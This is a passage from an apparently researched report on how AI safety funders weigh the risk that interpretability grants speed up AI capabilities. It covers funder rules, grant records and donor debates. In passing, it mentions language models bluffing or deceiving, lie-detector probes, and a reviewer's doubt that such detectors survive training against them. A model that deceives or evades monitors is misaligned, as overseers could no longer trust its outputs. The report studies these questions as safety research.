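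The agenda has several questions about how safety relates to capability. Schmidt Sciences asks what evidence would show that an intervention had changed a model's learned goals rather than improved its performance in familiar conditions. It also asks when methods of overseeing very capable models constrain what those models aim for, "rather than merely improving supervised-task performance". NSF had used a similar distinction between safety and ordinary performance to decide which proposals to accept. Schmidt Sciences treats the distinction as a subject for research and does not require applicants to show that their own projects fall on the safety side.

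It also asks whether richer world models (a model's internal picture of how its surroundings work) make AI more robust or mainly help it get around constraints. In the second case, a gain in capability might directly undermine safety. Other questions invite research that could plainly help developers, such as whether models can learn from partial feedback on their reasoning as well as on their final answers. A good method would let overseers shape how a model thinks, and companies could also use it to train models that reason better.

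Two exclusions in the agenda concern capabilities. Schmidt Sciences will not fund generic evaluations of what models can do unless applicants connect them to safety or to a decision threshold, and it will not fund near-term product engineering. Excluding product engineering may keep out some projects with high spillover, but the same list also excludes safeguards such as input and output filters, which add almost nothing to what a model can do.

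Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) answers questions about eligibility, staffing and payment but does not mention capability gains. Its only question about what is out of scope concerns policy advocacy. For-profit companies cannot lead projects but may join them as partners, so an AI developer could take part in funded research and learn the results before publication.

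When Schmidt Sciences explains why philanthropy should fund safety work, it distinguishes that work from capability work. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that companies often have weaker commercial incentives to do basic safety science than to improve capabilities and products. The argument does not address how companies might use the results of philanthropic grants.

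As of 20 September 2026, Schmidt Sciences had not marked any of the 47 projects on its trustworthy AI programme page as a 2026 award. Until it names the winners, outsiders can judge the rules of the two calls but not how reviewers applied them.

### Two funders with rules on capability gains

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, has a stricter written rule than NSF. It gives researchers free access to a cluster of 256 A100 AI chips. Its conditions of use exclude "work which improves general capabilities" and work that improves safety only as a consequence of improving those capabilities. CAIS defines general capabilities by example, listing accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments, and reasoning on typical problems.

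The second part of this rule is close to NSF's. The first part goes further, because it covers capability gains even when they contribute nothing to the project's safety benefit. CAIS would not need the first part if it only wanted to keep capability research relabelled as safety research off the cluster. The wording therefore suggests that CAIS is concerned about capability progress itself, though it does not give its reasons.

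Taken literally, the first part of the rule would exclude much good safety research, since many methods that make a model more reliable also make it slightly more accurate. CAIS staff approve projects individually and may apply the rule less strictly. They are especially keen to support transparency, which covers much of interpretability. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists a paper by Arthur Conmy, Neel Nanda and colleagues, so well-known interpretability researchers have used the cluster.

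The same list includes projects that improve particular skills, such as methods for detecting malware on Android phones and a dataset for finding software vulnerabilities. The rule concerns general capabilities, so it can allow progress in a narrow field such as computer security. But narrow skills can also be dangerous. For example, an attacker could use a better vulnerability detector to find software to attack.

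CAIS's rule also applies to Schmidt Sciences grantees who use its cluster, even though Schmidt Sciences' own calls have no equivalent. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside applications to the cluster only from researchers with Schmidt Sciences grants for AI safety. Grantees can avoid the rule by using other computers, and Schmidt Sciences offers them either money for computing or access to its own resources.

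The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, has a policy on a different kind of capability, the skills that help AI systems cooperate. An AI system that understands others well can cooperate with them better, but it can also deceive and manipulate them. Likewise, the ability to make binding commitments helps a system keep an agreement or carry out a threat. The foundation therefore seeks "differential progress on cooperative intelligence", meaning progress on skills that benefit society in many settings relative to skills that are equally useful for harm.

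This standard requires weighing benefits against harms, and the foundation openly wants to advance some capabilities. A tool that let one AI system inspect another's internals would be a difficult case because it could help the two systems verify each other's promises but also show one how to exploit the other.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also considers how likely very similar work is to happen soon without its funding. Its *Assessment Criteria* lists this under neglectedness, with commercial value as one consideration. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call that the foundation issued with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and two other funders, includes a related test of "philanthropic fit". Applicants must identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

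These tests would exclude many projects with obvious commercial uses, but they do not assess what else a neglected project might make possible. The funders of the joint call also consider applications together. One of them, Google DeepMind, trains frontier models, and its staff could learn of a promising idea before anyone decides whether to fund it.

### Three projects under the rules

A narrow scope and a rule aimed at capability gains can lead to opposite decisions about the same project. In the first of three invented examples, a language model bluffs on medical questions, meaning it confidently gives answers it has no basis for. Out of 1,000 questions, 400 are too hard for it, and it bluffs on a quarter of those, or 100. Researchers study its activations, find where its reasoning goes wrong and strengthen the weak steps. Now only 200 questions are too hard, and the model still bluffs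 on a quarter of them, or 50.

The model misleads users half as often, but only because it has become better at medicine. On questions it can't answer correctly, it is as likely as before to give a confident answer. NSF's and CAIS's rules would both exclude the project because the whole safety gain comes from better performance. The project could go ahead under the Schmidt Sciences scope rule because the researchers measure its effect on claims made with misleading confidence.

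The second project is the lie detector from the beginning of this report, with an added experiment in which the probe chooses the best of twenty drafts. Its main safety benefit comes from catching false statements, so NSF's rule would probably allow it. Schmidt Sciences would not object to its scope either. CAIS's rule, read literally, would exclude it because choosing among drafts raises accuracy on ordinary questions.

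In the third, a team studies the network that processes a self-driving car's camera images. The team trains a probe to detect when an image is unlike the network's training data, so that the car can slow down and alert the driver. The car gets no better at recognising objects. The NSF and CAIS rules allow the project, but Schmidt Sciences would exclude it because it has nothing to do with deception in language models.

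| Project | NSF rule | CAIS rule | Schmidt Sciences interpretability scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bluffs through better reasoning | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Lie detector that also selects drafts | Probably allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Monitor for unfamiliar driving scenes | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |

Of these three projects, the narrow scope excludes the one with the least spillover and admits the one that depends entirely on a capability gain. Reviewers might still reject the bluffing project, because under the first criterion they consider whether a proposal engages with the intention behind the research agenda. The scope rule probably also lowers spillover across the programme, since most research on better reasoning never measures deception and the people doing it would not apply. How much the rule lowers spillover depends on who applies and how closely reviewers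 examine a token experiment on deception.

### Enforcement after an award

A project can change after approval, and its most useful result may be one that nobody foresaw. CAIS is best placed to respond because it asks lead researchers for an update three times a year and can temporarily or permanently suspend anyone who uses the cluster for work outside the approved research directions. It can cut off computing for a project that has drifted towards general capabilities, but it cannot withdraw a method the researchers have already found.

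NSF requires annual reports on multi-year grants and shares information from them with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The reports cover accomplishments, publications and products, so a partner that read them could notice a capability gain. But the scope rule applies to proposals, and the solicitation doesn't say what would happen if a funded project later produced such a gain.

Schmidt Sciences usually pays for multi-year projects under its trustworthy AI programme through a series of one-year gifts, and each renewal depends on progress towards the goals in the proposal. A team that abandoned its safety goals for capability work could therefore lose its next payment, but one that met them and also found a way to build stronger models could still expect renewal. Schmidt Sciences says in the FAQ for the joint call that it does not seek ownership of the intellectual property its awards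 produce, so the researchers and their institution would normally decide whether to publish or license such a method.

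## What published grant records say about spillover

Calls for proposals show what a funder is willing to consider, but not how its staff weighed any one project. Outsiders depend on grant write-ups for that, and funders differ widely in how much of their reasoning they publish.

### What each funder publishes

The Long-Term Future Fund explained many of its early grants at length. In spring 2021 it gave $200,000 to David Krueger for a new deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge. Adam Gleave's write-up, published by EA Funds with the round, covers the case for academic safety labs, the strength of the prospective PhD students and the local shortage of computing. Krueger could spend the money as he liked, and Gleave thought the main risk was that he might support a student the fund would not have chosen. Gleave also thought that mentors might soon become plentiful, which would make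 the lab less influential. He did not discuss whether a new deep learning group would add to capabilities.

In an earlier decision, concern about capabilities research was a reason to make the grant. In 2019 the fund gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before a PhD. The manager who recommended the grant feared that people on a conventional academic path could easily go straight into capabilities research, and generally considered such research harmful even when the researchers cared about safety. Time for independent study would let them think about safety first.

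Applications to the fund rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and long explanations became rarer. Managers explained 15 of the grants they made between January 2022 and April 2023, and described well over a hundred others in a single line each. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their work.

Even a one-line grant entry can mention spillover. In March 2023 the fund gave Nicholas Kees Dupuis $120,000 to find ways of making language models useful for alignment research "without advancing capabilities". The previous summer it gave Quinn Dougherty $9,000 for a workshop, partly to evaluate how hazardous a new alignment research programme might be. Neither was an interpretability grant, and avoiding or assessing harm was part of both projects. A manager's private doubts about a project would be much less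 likely to appear in such a short entry.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages are mostly short and give the recipient, sum and purpose but little of the reasoning. Manifund aims for much more openness, publishing the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the sum and the regrantor's own write-up. Its write-up form has separate headings for the points in favour of a grant, the donor's main reservations, the reasoning behind the amount, and conflicts of interest. In one example, the regrantor's reservation was that independent alignment researchers without a mentor don't have a great track record. Manifund claims to provide more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker, though some of its pages are just as brief as other funders'. One regrantor's list gives only a title and a sum for each grant, including $1,500 for a workshop on interpretability for vision models.

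### Sixteen interpretability grants

The table below covers 13 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and three from Manifund. The 13 are all the fund's public grants of $10,000 or more between January 2022 and April 2023 whose descriptions mention interpretability or something interpretable, plus one on steering. The Manifund grants are hand-picked. Two went to the same research group, and one paid for a widely used tool. This sample cannot show how often either funder considers spillover, and it has no bearing on Open Philanthropy's grants.

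| Recipient | Funder | Sum | Date | Purpose | Published account | Capability spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Long-Term Future Fund | $63,259 | April 2022 | PhD on what makes neural networks tend towards interpretability | One line | Not mentioned |
| Nicholas Greig | Long-Term Future Fund | $12,990 | April 2022 | Neural network interpretability | One line | Not mentioned |
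| Anonymous | Long-Term Future Fund | $43,600 | June 2022 | Independent interpretability research and engineering practice | One line | Not mentioned |
| Anonymous | Long-Term Future Fund | $48,000 | September 2022 | Alignment and interpretability research after a training programme | One line | Not mentioned |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Long-Term Future Fund | $20,000 | October 2022 | Preventing hidden messages in interpretable representations | One line | Not mentioned |
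| Joseph Bloom | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | February 2023 | Circuits in decision transformers | Reasons | Not mentioned |
| Andrei Alexandru | Long-Term Future Fund | $11,300 | February 2023 | Computing costs for an interpretability challenge | One line | Not mentioned |
| Jessica Rumbelow | Long-Term Future Fund | $195,000 | March 2023 | Starting Leap Laboratories | Reasons | Not mentioned |
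| Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues | Long-Term Future Fund | $167,480 | March 2023 | Detecting dishonesty from activations | Reasons | Not mentioned |
| Alexander Turner and team | Long-Term Future Fund | $115,411 | March 2023 | Steering a model by changing its internal influences | Reasons | Not mentioned |
| Andrey Tumas | Long-Term Future Fund | $30,000 | March 2023 | Theory of how to interpret a model's picture of the world | One line | Not mentioned |
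| Alexander Turner | Long-Term Future Fund | $220,000 | April 2023 | Interpretability of reinforcement learning, and how training shapes values | Reasons | Not mentioned |
| Joshua Reiners | Long-Term Future Fund | $16,300 | April 2023 | Interpretable directions in a small language model | One line | Not mentioned |
| Founders of Timaeus | Manifund | $143,200 | August 2023 | Testing developmental interpretability | Proposal and later review | Discussed by the applicants |
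| Neuronpedia | Manifund | $2,500 | 2023 | Website for examining features | Short later account | Not mentioned |
| Timaeus | Manifund | $80,680 | Closed August 2026 | Four follow-up projects | Closing report | Not mentioned |

Eight of the 13 Long-Term Future Fund entries are single lines, so it means very little that they don't mention spillover. In the other five, fund managers gave their reasons for the grant and did not mention capability spillover. Those five include the fund's four largest grants in the sample and account for about $748,000 of the $993,000 it awarded across all 13.

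Politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the managers published other awkward doubts. When the fund gave the AI company Conjecture $72,827 to bring alignment researchers together with AI researchers and entrepreneurs in Japan, Caleb Parikh published his concerns about the chief executive's integrity and judgement. He also worried that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway and would now spend that money on something less useful. He estimated that these concerns reduced the grant's cost-effectiveness by about three-quarters. A manager with an equally serious worry about spillover could have published it too. The five write-ups are therefore modest evidence that spillover did not weigh heavily in those decisions, though a manager may have considered it briefly and left it out.

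### Developmental interpretability

The one clear discussion of spillover comes from Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, who later founded Timaeus. In 2023 they asked for money to spend six months testing a new research agenda called developmental interpretability. It studies how structure forms inside a network during training, whereas most interpretability researchers examine the network afterwards. It looks in particular at phase transitions, when the network's internal organisation changes in a distinct step.

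The team planned to look for these transitions in several models whose internal structure researchers already partly understood. At each transition, they would identify which weights were driving the change, then compare their findings with the structures visible at the end of training. If the approach worked, it might lead to tools that could scale to large models.

In a Manifund proposal for developmental interpretability research, under a heading about how the project could be actively harmful, the team wrote that this work, like other forms of interpretability, could accidentally accelerate capabilities. They declined to describe how. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less confident about the longer term, so they included a fellowship to assess capability risks and listed a confidential assessment among the project's goals.

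An outsider can guess at one route to spillover. If an ability appears at a phase transition, a developer who knew the cause might be able to trigger the transition with less training. The team may have had a quite different route in mind, and publishing the details could have helped developers use it.

The question about harm is broad, but a regrantor could use the answer to screen applications. The planned assessment was more specific. People who understood the research would carry it out during the project, when the likely uses of the results would be clearer than at the application stage. But the published goals do not include a level of risk at which the team would stop work or withhold results. The team was also, in effect, proposing to commission an assessment of its own agenda, which it hoped would become one of the main branches of alignment research.

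Four regrantors supported the project, with Evan Hubinger as the main funder. According to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Hubinger had mentored Hoogland and could use private knowledge of the value of his work. He could also have asked Hoogland about risks that the proposal left out. Ryan Kidd, another of the four, lists neglected safety work with a good trade-off between safety and capabilities among his grantmaking priorities. Kidd probably considered the proposal's section on that subject, but his stated priorities do not show how he weighed it. The applicants included that section themselves, so its presence is not evidence that a regrantor required it.

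Timaeus later asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 for four more projects and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) accounts for each of them:

- Work on evaluations based on understanding a model fed into a paper on how compressible models are. Other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas, which made the original project less valuable.
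- The team did not build its planned detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Someone else independently proposed a similar project and completed it successfully.
- Research on whether training favours simple but deceptive solutions led to a position paper, and the applied side continued in work on biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training.
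- The team dropped a study of jailbreaks that use many examples, and took up related questions in a project called *Elicitation without Backpropagation*.

Timaeus did not report on capability risks in this update, and had no particular reason to, since the confidential assessment belonged to the first grant. But the project outcomes are still relevant to spillover. In two of the four projects, other people independently pursued similar ideas. If that is common, the grants affect both safety and capabilities less than they appear to. The dropped jailbreak study also shows that a funder who screens a proposal for spillover may end up paying for different work.

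### A lie detector and a steering project

In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund supported a real project much like the lie detector in the opening example. Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues wanted to extend a method that looks for a direction in a model's activations corresponding to truth. The method relies on the fact that the probability that a statement is true and the probability that its negation is true should add up to 1. The team proposed adding constraints that link two statements. For example, the probability that both are true cannot exceed the probability that either one is.

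Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, considered whether success would help with alignment and whether this team was likely to succeed. The applicants had no established research record, but they had strong references, including one from Colin Burns, who helped develop the original method. Larsen had a serious technical doubt about whether success would help, because he expected the detector to work in average cases but fail once developers trained a model against it. A company could then discover that its model was deceptive but be unable to use the detector to fix the problem. He still thought better detection was worthwhile, because a warning could strengthen the case for halting capabilities growth.

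Larsen therefore considered capabilities only as something a detector might help to slow. He did not consider that a developer might use the same detector to choose the best of a model's drafts. His technical doubt also applies to that use. Picking the best of twenty drafts only mildly favours those that happen to fool the detector, but picking from thousands favours them more strongly. If Larsen was right, the method's weakness would limit both its safety value and its capability spillover.

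Oliver Habryka gave a different kind of reason for funding Alexander Turner. Turner's team received $115,411 for steering research, and Turner then received $220,000 for another year. Habryka was not very excited about Turner's research directions, but he considered the grants among the fund's best of recent years. Turner kept producing interesting results in areas Habryka had expected to be fruitless, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed he was partly wrong. He described steering as an "obvious thing to try that could maybe help" and wanted the field to try it thoroughly.

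Habryka's main regret concerned Turner's earlier mathematical work on why AI systems might seek power, whose formal presentation led many people to interpret it too strongly. He did not mention that steering might also improve a product. He did mention AI companies as rival employers. He aimed for stipends about 30% below industry pay, adjusted for the costs of self-employment, partly so that low stipends would not drive talented people into industry. A grant that keeps an interpretability researcher out of a capabilities team prevents some spillover, although Habryka's stated concern was losing useful work.

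Larsen also considered what would happen without a grant when he recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study decision transformers, which choose actions much as a language model chooses words. He thought interpretability was neglected for models that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). Without the grant, he expected Bloom to look for other funding or try for an engineering job at a safety organisation. On this account, Bloom would have pursued safety work either way, so the grant was not keeping him out of a capabilities team.

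### Tools that anyone can use

A $195,000 grant to Jessica Rumbelow paid for the first year of Leap Laboratories, which planned an interpretability engine that would work on any kind of model. Matthew Gray explained his recommendation of the grant in two sentences. He thought trends in AI development created a need for methods that do not depend on a particular type of model, and he valued interpretability research because other people can easily verify and replicate it. Both qualities also make research easier for commercial developers to adopt, because an engine for any model would work on theirs and they could check the results before relying on them.

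Adoption of an open-source tool is ambiguous evidence for a funder. Manifund counts Neuronpedia's adoption by frontier developers as a success, but the users could be product teams. To check, Manifund would need to know which teams used the site and what they did with the results, and the funder of a small public website is unlikely to find out.

### Reasons for refusal

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants. Outsiders know very little about the other 615. *Select examples of adverse selection*, by one of the fund's grantmakers, gives a partial view through nine anonymised cases, some with altered or merged details. One application had plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements, but after reading it carefully, the managers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research and turned it down.

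The other eight cases mostly involve poor results from earlier grants, doubtful competence or misconduct, and none concerns capabilities. The grantmaker did not say whether the project with the buzzwords involved interpretability, or whether the managers thought it harmful or merely outside the fund's purpose. Like NSF's rule, the refusal deals with capability work labeled as safety work. The list includes no project with both a real safety benefit and a large side effect on capabilities, which would be harder to judge.

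The fund's usual reason for refusing a project was that the expected results did not justify the cost. Concern about spillover could be part of that judgement without being recorded separately. One manager led each assessment and scored the application from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which rose from 2.5 to 2.9 in the summer of 2023. If three managers gave an interpretability project 4, 3 and 1, with the 1 reflecting concern about spillover, the average would be 2.67, enough for a grant before the change but not after it. The public would see a one-line entry if the fund made the grant and nothing if it refused.

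The fund had an absolute rule against supporting projects it expected to be harmful on balance, however much money it raised. An interpretability project with some spillover could still pass if the managers expected its safety benefits to outweigh the harm from spillover.

To attract donations, the fund also published lists of invented projects based on real applications near its threshold. Its August 2023 example of a project it could afford was a $120,000 stipend for work on a new interpretability method. That November it listed several projects it had narrowly turned down for lack of money, including a $50,000 plan to study what language models know and build lie detectors for them, and a $100,000 request to finish a PhD partly on developmental interpretability. The third list, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*, includes $6,000 for weekend work on replacing the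 features found by sparse autoencoders with short Python programs and measuring how much worse the language model became at predicting text. That list doesn't indicate which projects were narrowly accepted and which were narrowly refused.

Capability spillover does not appear as a reason for refusal in any of the three lists, but the fund meant them to show donors what more money would buy. A project it rejected as harmful would not belong on them, because extra donations would not have changed the decision.

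Manifund leaves some unsuccessful proposals online. *Novel research agenda towards a comprehensive theory of interpretability* sought support for a theoretical project by Thane Ruthenis and raised nothing. The only comment on the page is from someone consistently impressed by Ruthenis's writing elsewhere. Because each Manifund regrantor decides independently, a project can fail without anyone refusing it, so there may be no explanation to publish.

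Overlooking another funder's refusal matters more when the worst projects could do great harm. In a reply to the list of nine cases, a commenter who had helped found the forecasting company Manifold doubted that Manifund should put much effort into learning why other funders had rejected a project. The commenter imagined 100 projects: one worth +1,000, four worth −100 each and the rest worth nothing. Funding all of them would yield +600, and a cautious funder might miss the one great success. If two projects were instead worth +1,000 each and three −1,000 each, funding everything would yield −1,000, and careful filtering would be much more valuable. The commenter thought the first pattern more realistic. Another participant objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can do far more damage than its cost. A small interpretability grant that led to a major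 capability advance would be an example.

### Why grantmakers keep reasons private

The grantmaker who compiled the nine cases also explained why the fund rarely publishes its reasons for rejecting applications. Some assessments depend on private information. Write-ups take time and can look like an attack on someone with less power. Other funders may give a published rejection too much weight, and promising people may not apply if they risk public criticism. These reasons apply especially to spillover, because a reader could easily take a remark that a project might speed up dangerous AI as an accusation against the researcher.

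The grantmaker also listed the drawback that other funders often do not ask whether the Long-Term Future Fund has already rejected a project, and applicants do not always tell them. Other grantmakers or private donors later supported many of the projects in the nine cases. If the fund had rejected an interpretability project because of spillover and not shared the reason, the next funder might have approved it without considering the risk.

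Some information is also dangerous to publish. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that a few applicants asked for privacy because details of their work could cause harm if they spread. The manager thought it very important that at least one such fund accept these projects without requiring public reports. Most requests for anonymity were for other reasons, such as not wanting a public association with the fund's community. Manifund, which publishes everything, advised people with sensitive projects to approach other donors. The interpretability projects with the most worrying spillover are therefore among the least likely to have a full public record. A grantmaker who saw a specific way a project could advance capabilities would have good reason not to describe it.

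## How grantmakers explain their interpretability funding

Grantmakers keep many of their reasons private, but some have explained in general terms why they fund interpretability and how much they worry about spillover. They were discussing whole programmes, so they could raise concerns that a write-up of a single grant might leave out.

### Who uses the results first

One of Open Philanthropy's two motivations for its 2025 call was to have safety techniques ready for AI agents that work at nearly human level. Staff wanted to prepare for the chance that AI would automate most knowledge work within a few years, and they were especially concerned that such systems might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. On this view, interpretability helps make the science of how AI systems think more rigorous, which gives people better ways to shape and monitor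 them.

This works only if whoever trains or runs a powerful model adopts the research. That is usually an AI company, because outsiders rarely have access to a frontier model's internals. The same company is also the most likely to benefit from any spillover. The theory therefore depends on the company's safety staff using a finding before its product staff gain too much from it, and the call contains no argument that they will.

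The other motivation concerns AI systems far beyond human ability. Open Philanthropy expected many current safety techniques to fail on such systems, because the techniques rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. Staff wanted a principled theory for predicting how a model will act in new settings, and thought research into models' internal structure might help produce one.

Whether a grant helps depends on whether it speeds up such a theory more than it speeds up superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory is ten years away and superintelligence is twelve, a margin of two years. A grant that brings the theory forward by a year and superintelligence by six months increases the margin to two and a half years. If the same grant brought superintelligence forward by eighteen months, the margin would shrink to a year and a half, and the grant would have done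 harm even though the research succeeded.

Schmidt Sciences makes a narrower case, calling interpretability "uniquely promising" for reducing the risks of deceptive behaviour in language models, mainly because probes trained on labelled examples are currently the best way to detect such behaviour. It expects this kind of monitoring to be most valuable where people cannot easily check a model's answers. It also cites methods that steer models towards truthfulness in unfamiliar situations, and others that use a monitor's output as a reward in training. But it concedes that nobody has a universal detector and that steering does not yet make models completely truthful.

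Several groups could be the first to use this research. A company running a model could use a probe to trigger alerts, a company training one could use it to set rewards, and the public could see its results on a dashboard beside the model's answers. Even the dashboard would need the provider's cooperation unless the model's weights were public. Companies have a commercial reason to cooperate, which makes the safety benefit more likely but also harder to separate from capability spillover.

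Open Philanthropy observed in 2025 that interpretability methods rarely beat black-box ones. If Schmidt Sciences is right about probes, lie detectors are already an exception, so capability spillover from lie detectors is more likely.

The Long-Term Future Fund based its grants more on people than on a particular research agenda. In a public question-and-answer session, the fund described many of its grants as support for people whom safety organisations did not yet have room to hire (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Asya Bergal, then a fund manager, thought that funding a smart person to try AI safety research was a very good use of money. If the person turned out to be good, she would in a sense have "paid for a whole lifetime of high-quality AI safety research". This assumes that the person stays in safety research rather than moving to a capabilities team.

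### A standard for harmful projects

In the same 2020 session, someone asked what kinds of project could do net harm. The reply, apparently also by Bergal, first listed projects that speed up risky technologies without speeding up safety technologies more. This is a clear statement of differential progress. Less than a year later, Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, which had no such criterion.

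One manager would be unlikely to fund alignment research if an AI system's capabilities were perfectly entangled with its ability to learn human preferences, presumably because alignment would improve along with capabilities anyway. Funding safety research makes sense only if safety can improve separately from capabilities, and in that case a grant could advance capabilities instead.

According to another answer, the fund tried to be careful about projects that might do significant harm because of the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several funders can back a project alone, the funder that most underestimates the danger may decide for all of them. A manager estimated that this caution affected fewer than 10% of grant decisions, with a higher proportion in areas such as community building, biosecurity and policy. The estimate covers every kind of harm, so capability spillover probably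 affected a smaller share.

### The donor who kept the money

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund lost a large donation because of fear of spillover. Fund manager Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), and Caleb Parikh had published an appeal on the discussion site LessWrong for about $2.7 million over six months. The appeal included some reasons not to give. One was that the fund could not fully screen for or prevent harm by individual grantees, such as the spread of dangerous information, because it had less control over them than the head of an organisation has over staff. Zhang and Parikh considered this a structural problem and did not expect to solve it.

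A reader replied that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety was "actually a front for funding advancement of AI capabilities". They did not claim to know how true this was, but it seemed true enough to stop them from donating. They also objected that several people in the appeal had ties to Anthropic and other organisations they considered dangerous. They suggested that other donors might appreciate some reassurance that giving to the fund was not actively harmful.

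The reader's donation was large by the fund's standards. By 13 September, the fund had raised about $1.1 million, which became $3.3 million because Open Philanthropy was adding two dollars for each dollar from other donors. With the same matching, the reader's donation would have brought in $900,000 to $1.2 million.

Linch wrote that he could not convince the reader that donating was definitely beneficial, "because such a claim wouldn't be true". He doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could be more than about 60% or 70% confident of doing net good. He thought the most obvious way for the fund's projects to do harm was by advancing capabilities more than safety.

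Linch, speaking for himself, thought the fund's managers were well aware of the risk of spillover, but he expected them to differ on how much weight it deserved and which projects had the most spillover. By his account, they were on average more optimistic than LessWrong readers about aligning AI systems built with current methods, and he expected research on aligning such systems to have more spillover than other kinds. He guessed that the fund was more careful about spillover than most, and perhaps all, other major funders with similar aims.

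He also admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well and that he could not list the ten worst. Without such a record, his favourable comparison with other funders is only an impression. The fund had already described its reviews of past grants as informal in 2020, when it considered most grants too small to justify a detailed evaluation. By 2023 it was working with outside investigators to review past grants.

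Managers could raise concerns about one another's grants, and Linch tried to do so. He wrote that possibly none of his warnings had been about capabilities, as they more often concerned professional integrity or harm to other people. But he rarely assessed alignment grants, because his colleagues had more technical knowledge.

Linch conceded that donors with good judgement who cared above all about avoiding spillover could do so better than the fund if they knew of good projects to support directly. Another commenter suggested Orthogonal, a group whose culture they described as strongly opposed to advancing capabilities, even by accident.

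Oliver Habryka was also very worried and could offer little reassurance. He thought it unlikely that AI safety was a front for capabilities work. He found it more plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had captured the field and were using it mainly to increase their own influence, though he said this was only one way to see it. He tried "somewhat hard" to counteract the problem in his own evaluations, but by then he handled only a small minority of the fund's grants.

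Habryka did not mention spillover when he explained the fund's grants to Alexander Turner, but his comment in the thread suggests he may have considered it. If so, a detailed write-up that omits spillover is weaker evidence than it appears that the grantmaker did not consider it.

When a commenter asked how he had become so uncertain, Linch compared grants to slightly biased coin flips. If each of 100 grants has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the expected total is +20. The chance of a positive total is about 97% if the results are independent, but only 60% if all the grants depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together. One grant that did 50 units of harm would also usually outweigh the other 99.

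These numbers are invented, but Linch worried about both problems. Many interpretability grants share the assumption that developers will use the findings for safety soon enough. If that assumption is wrong, spreading money over more interpretability projects does not reduce the danger.

Another participant listed ways a promising alignment grant could backfire. It might advance capabilities directly, make models just safe enough for companies to push capabilities further than they otherwise would, or prevent a minor disaster that would have led people to take AI risk seriously. The participant still favoured funding such research, because capabilities would almost certainly outpace safety if nobody worked on alignment. Safety research might make dangerous AI arrive somewhat sooner, but the participant could not see how it would predictably make such AI more likely in the end.

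That is a good argument for funding some safety research. It is less useful to a funder choosing between two interpretability projects with the same expected safety benefit when one has much more capability spillover.

### The ten-to-one argument

The most detailed defence of the fund came from a second manager, almost certainly Lawrence Chan. The writer mentions working at ARC Evals, which worked on safety standards for AI companies, and Chan is the only manager the appeal places there. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) also includes him among the fund's grantmakers. Chan had recently assessed more of the fund's AI safety applications than any other manager.

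He began with history, arguing that when people from the safety community had advanced capabilities in the name of AI safety, they had almost always been trying to. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was not a side effect of alignment research, and OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately kept their models at the frontier.

Chan then argued that safety research should do far more for safety than for capabilities. Leaving aside foundational work, he thought research aimed at a goal was probably ten times as effective as research only incidentally related to it. He was unsure of the exact multiplier and gave no data for it.

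An illustration with invented numbers helps to test the argument. Let one unit of safety progress be what a typical year of safety research produces, and one unit of capability progress what a typical year of capabilities research produces. On Chan's estimate, a one-year interpretability grant yields 1 unit of safety progress and 0.1 of capability progress. Let h be the harm from one capability unit, measured in the benefit of one safety unit. The grant's net value is

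1 − 0.1h

so it does net harm only if h is greater than 10. In other words, a unit of capability progress would have to do more than ten times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good.

If the project also has a 1% chance of leading to a breakthrough worth 20 capability units, the expected capability progress rises by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, to 0.3. The grant's expected value then becomes negative once h exceeds 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, a threshold two-thirds lower than before.

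The funder might not learn of this danger from experience. If it made 50 such grants, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them led to a breakthrough, in which case its record would look as good as if the risk did not exist.

Chan also gave a reason to think h is small, though he thought people often overstated this reason. So many people already work on capabilities that it is easy to overestimate what one or two of them contribute. Suppose 20,000 researchers work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. The grant would then add 0.1% to a year's safety research but only 0.0005% to a year's capabilities research. The comparison is less favourable if capabilities researchers have already used up the easy ideas, because a new idea from interpretability could then be worth much more than an average year of capabilities research.

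Chan's exclusion of foundational research matters for interpretability. His multiplier may work well enough for a probe that detects one kind of lie, because the probe has a narrow purpose. But Open Philanthropy's second motivation calls for fundamental research, and a basic discovery about how networks learn could help safety and capabilities almost equally. If a grant for such research yielded 1 unit of safety progress and 0.5 units of capability progress, it would do net harm once h exceeded 2, even without a breakthrough.

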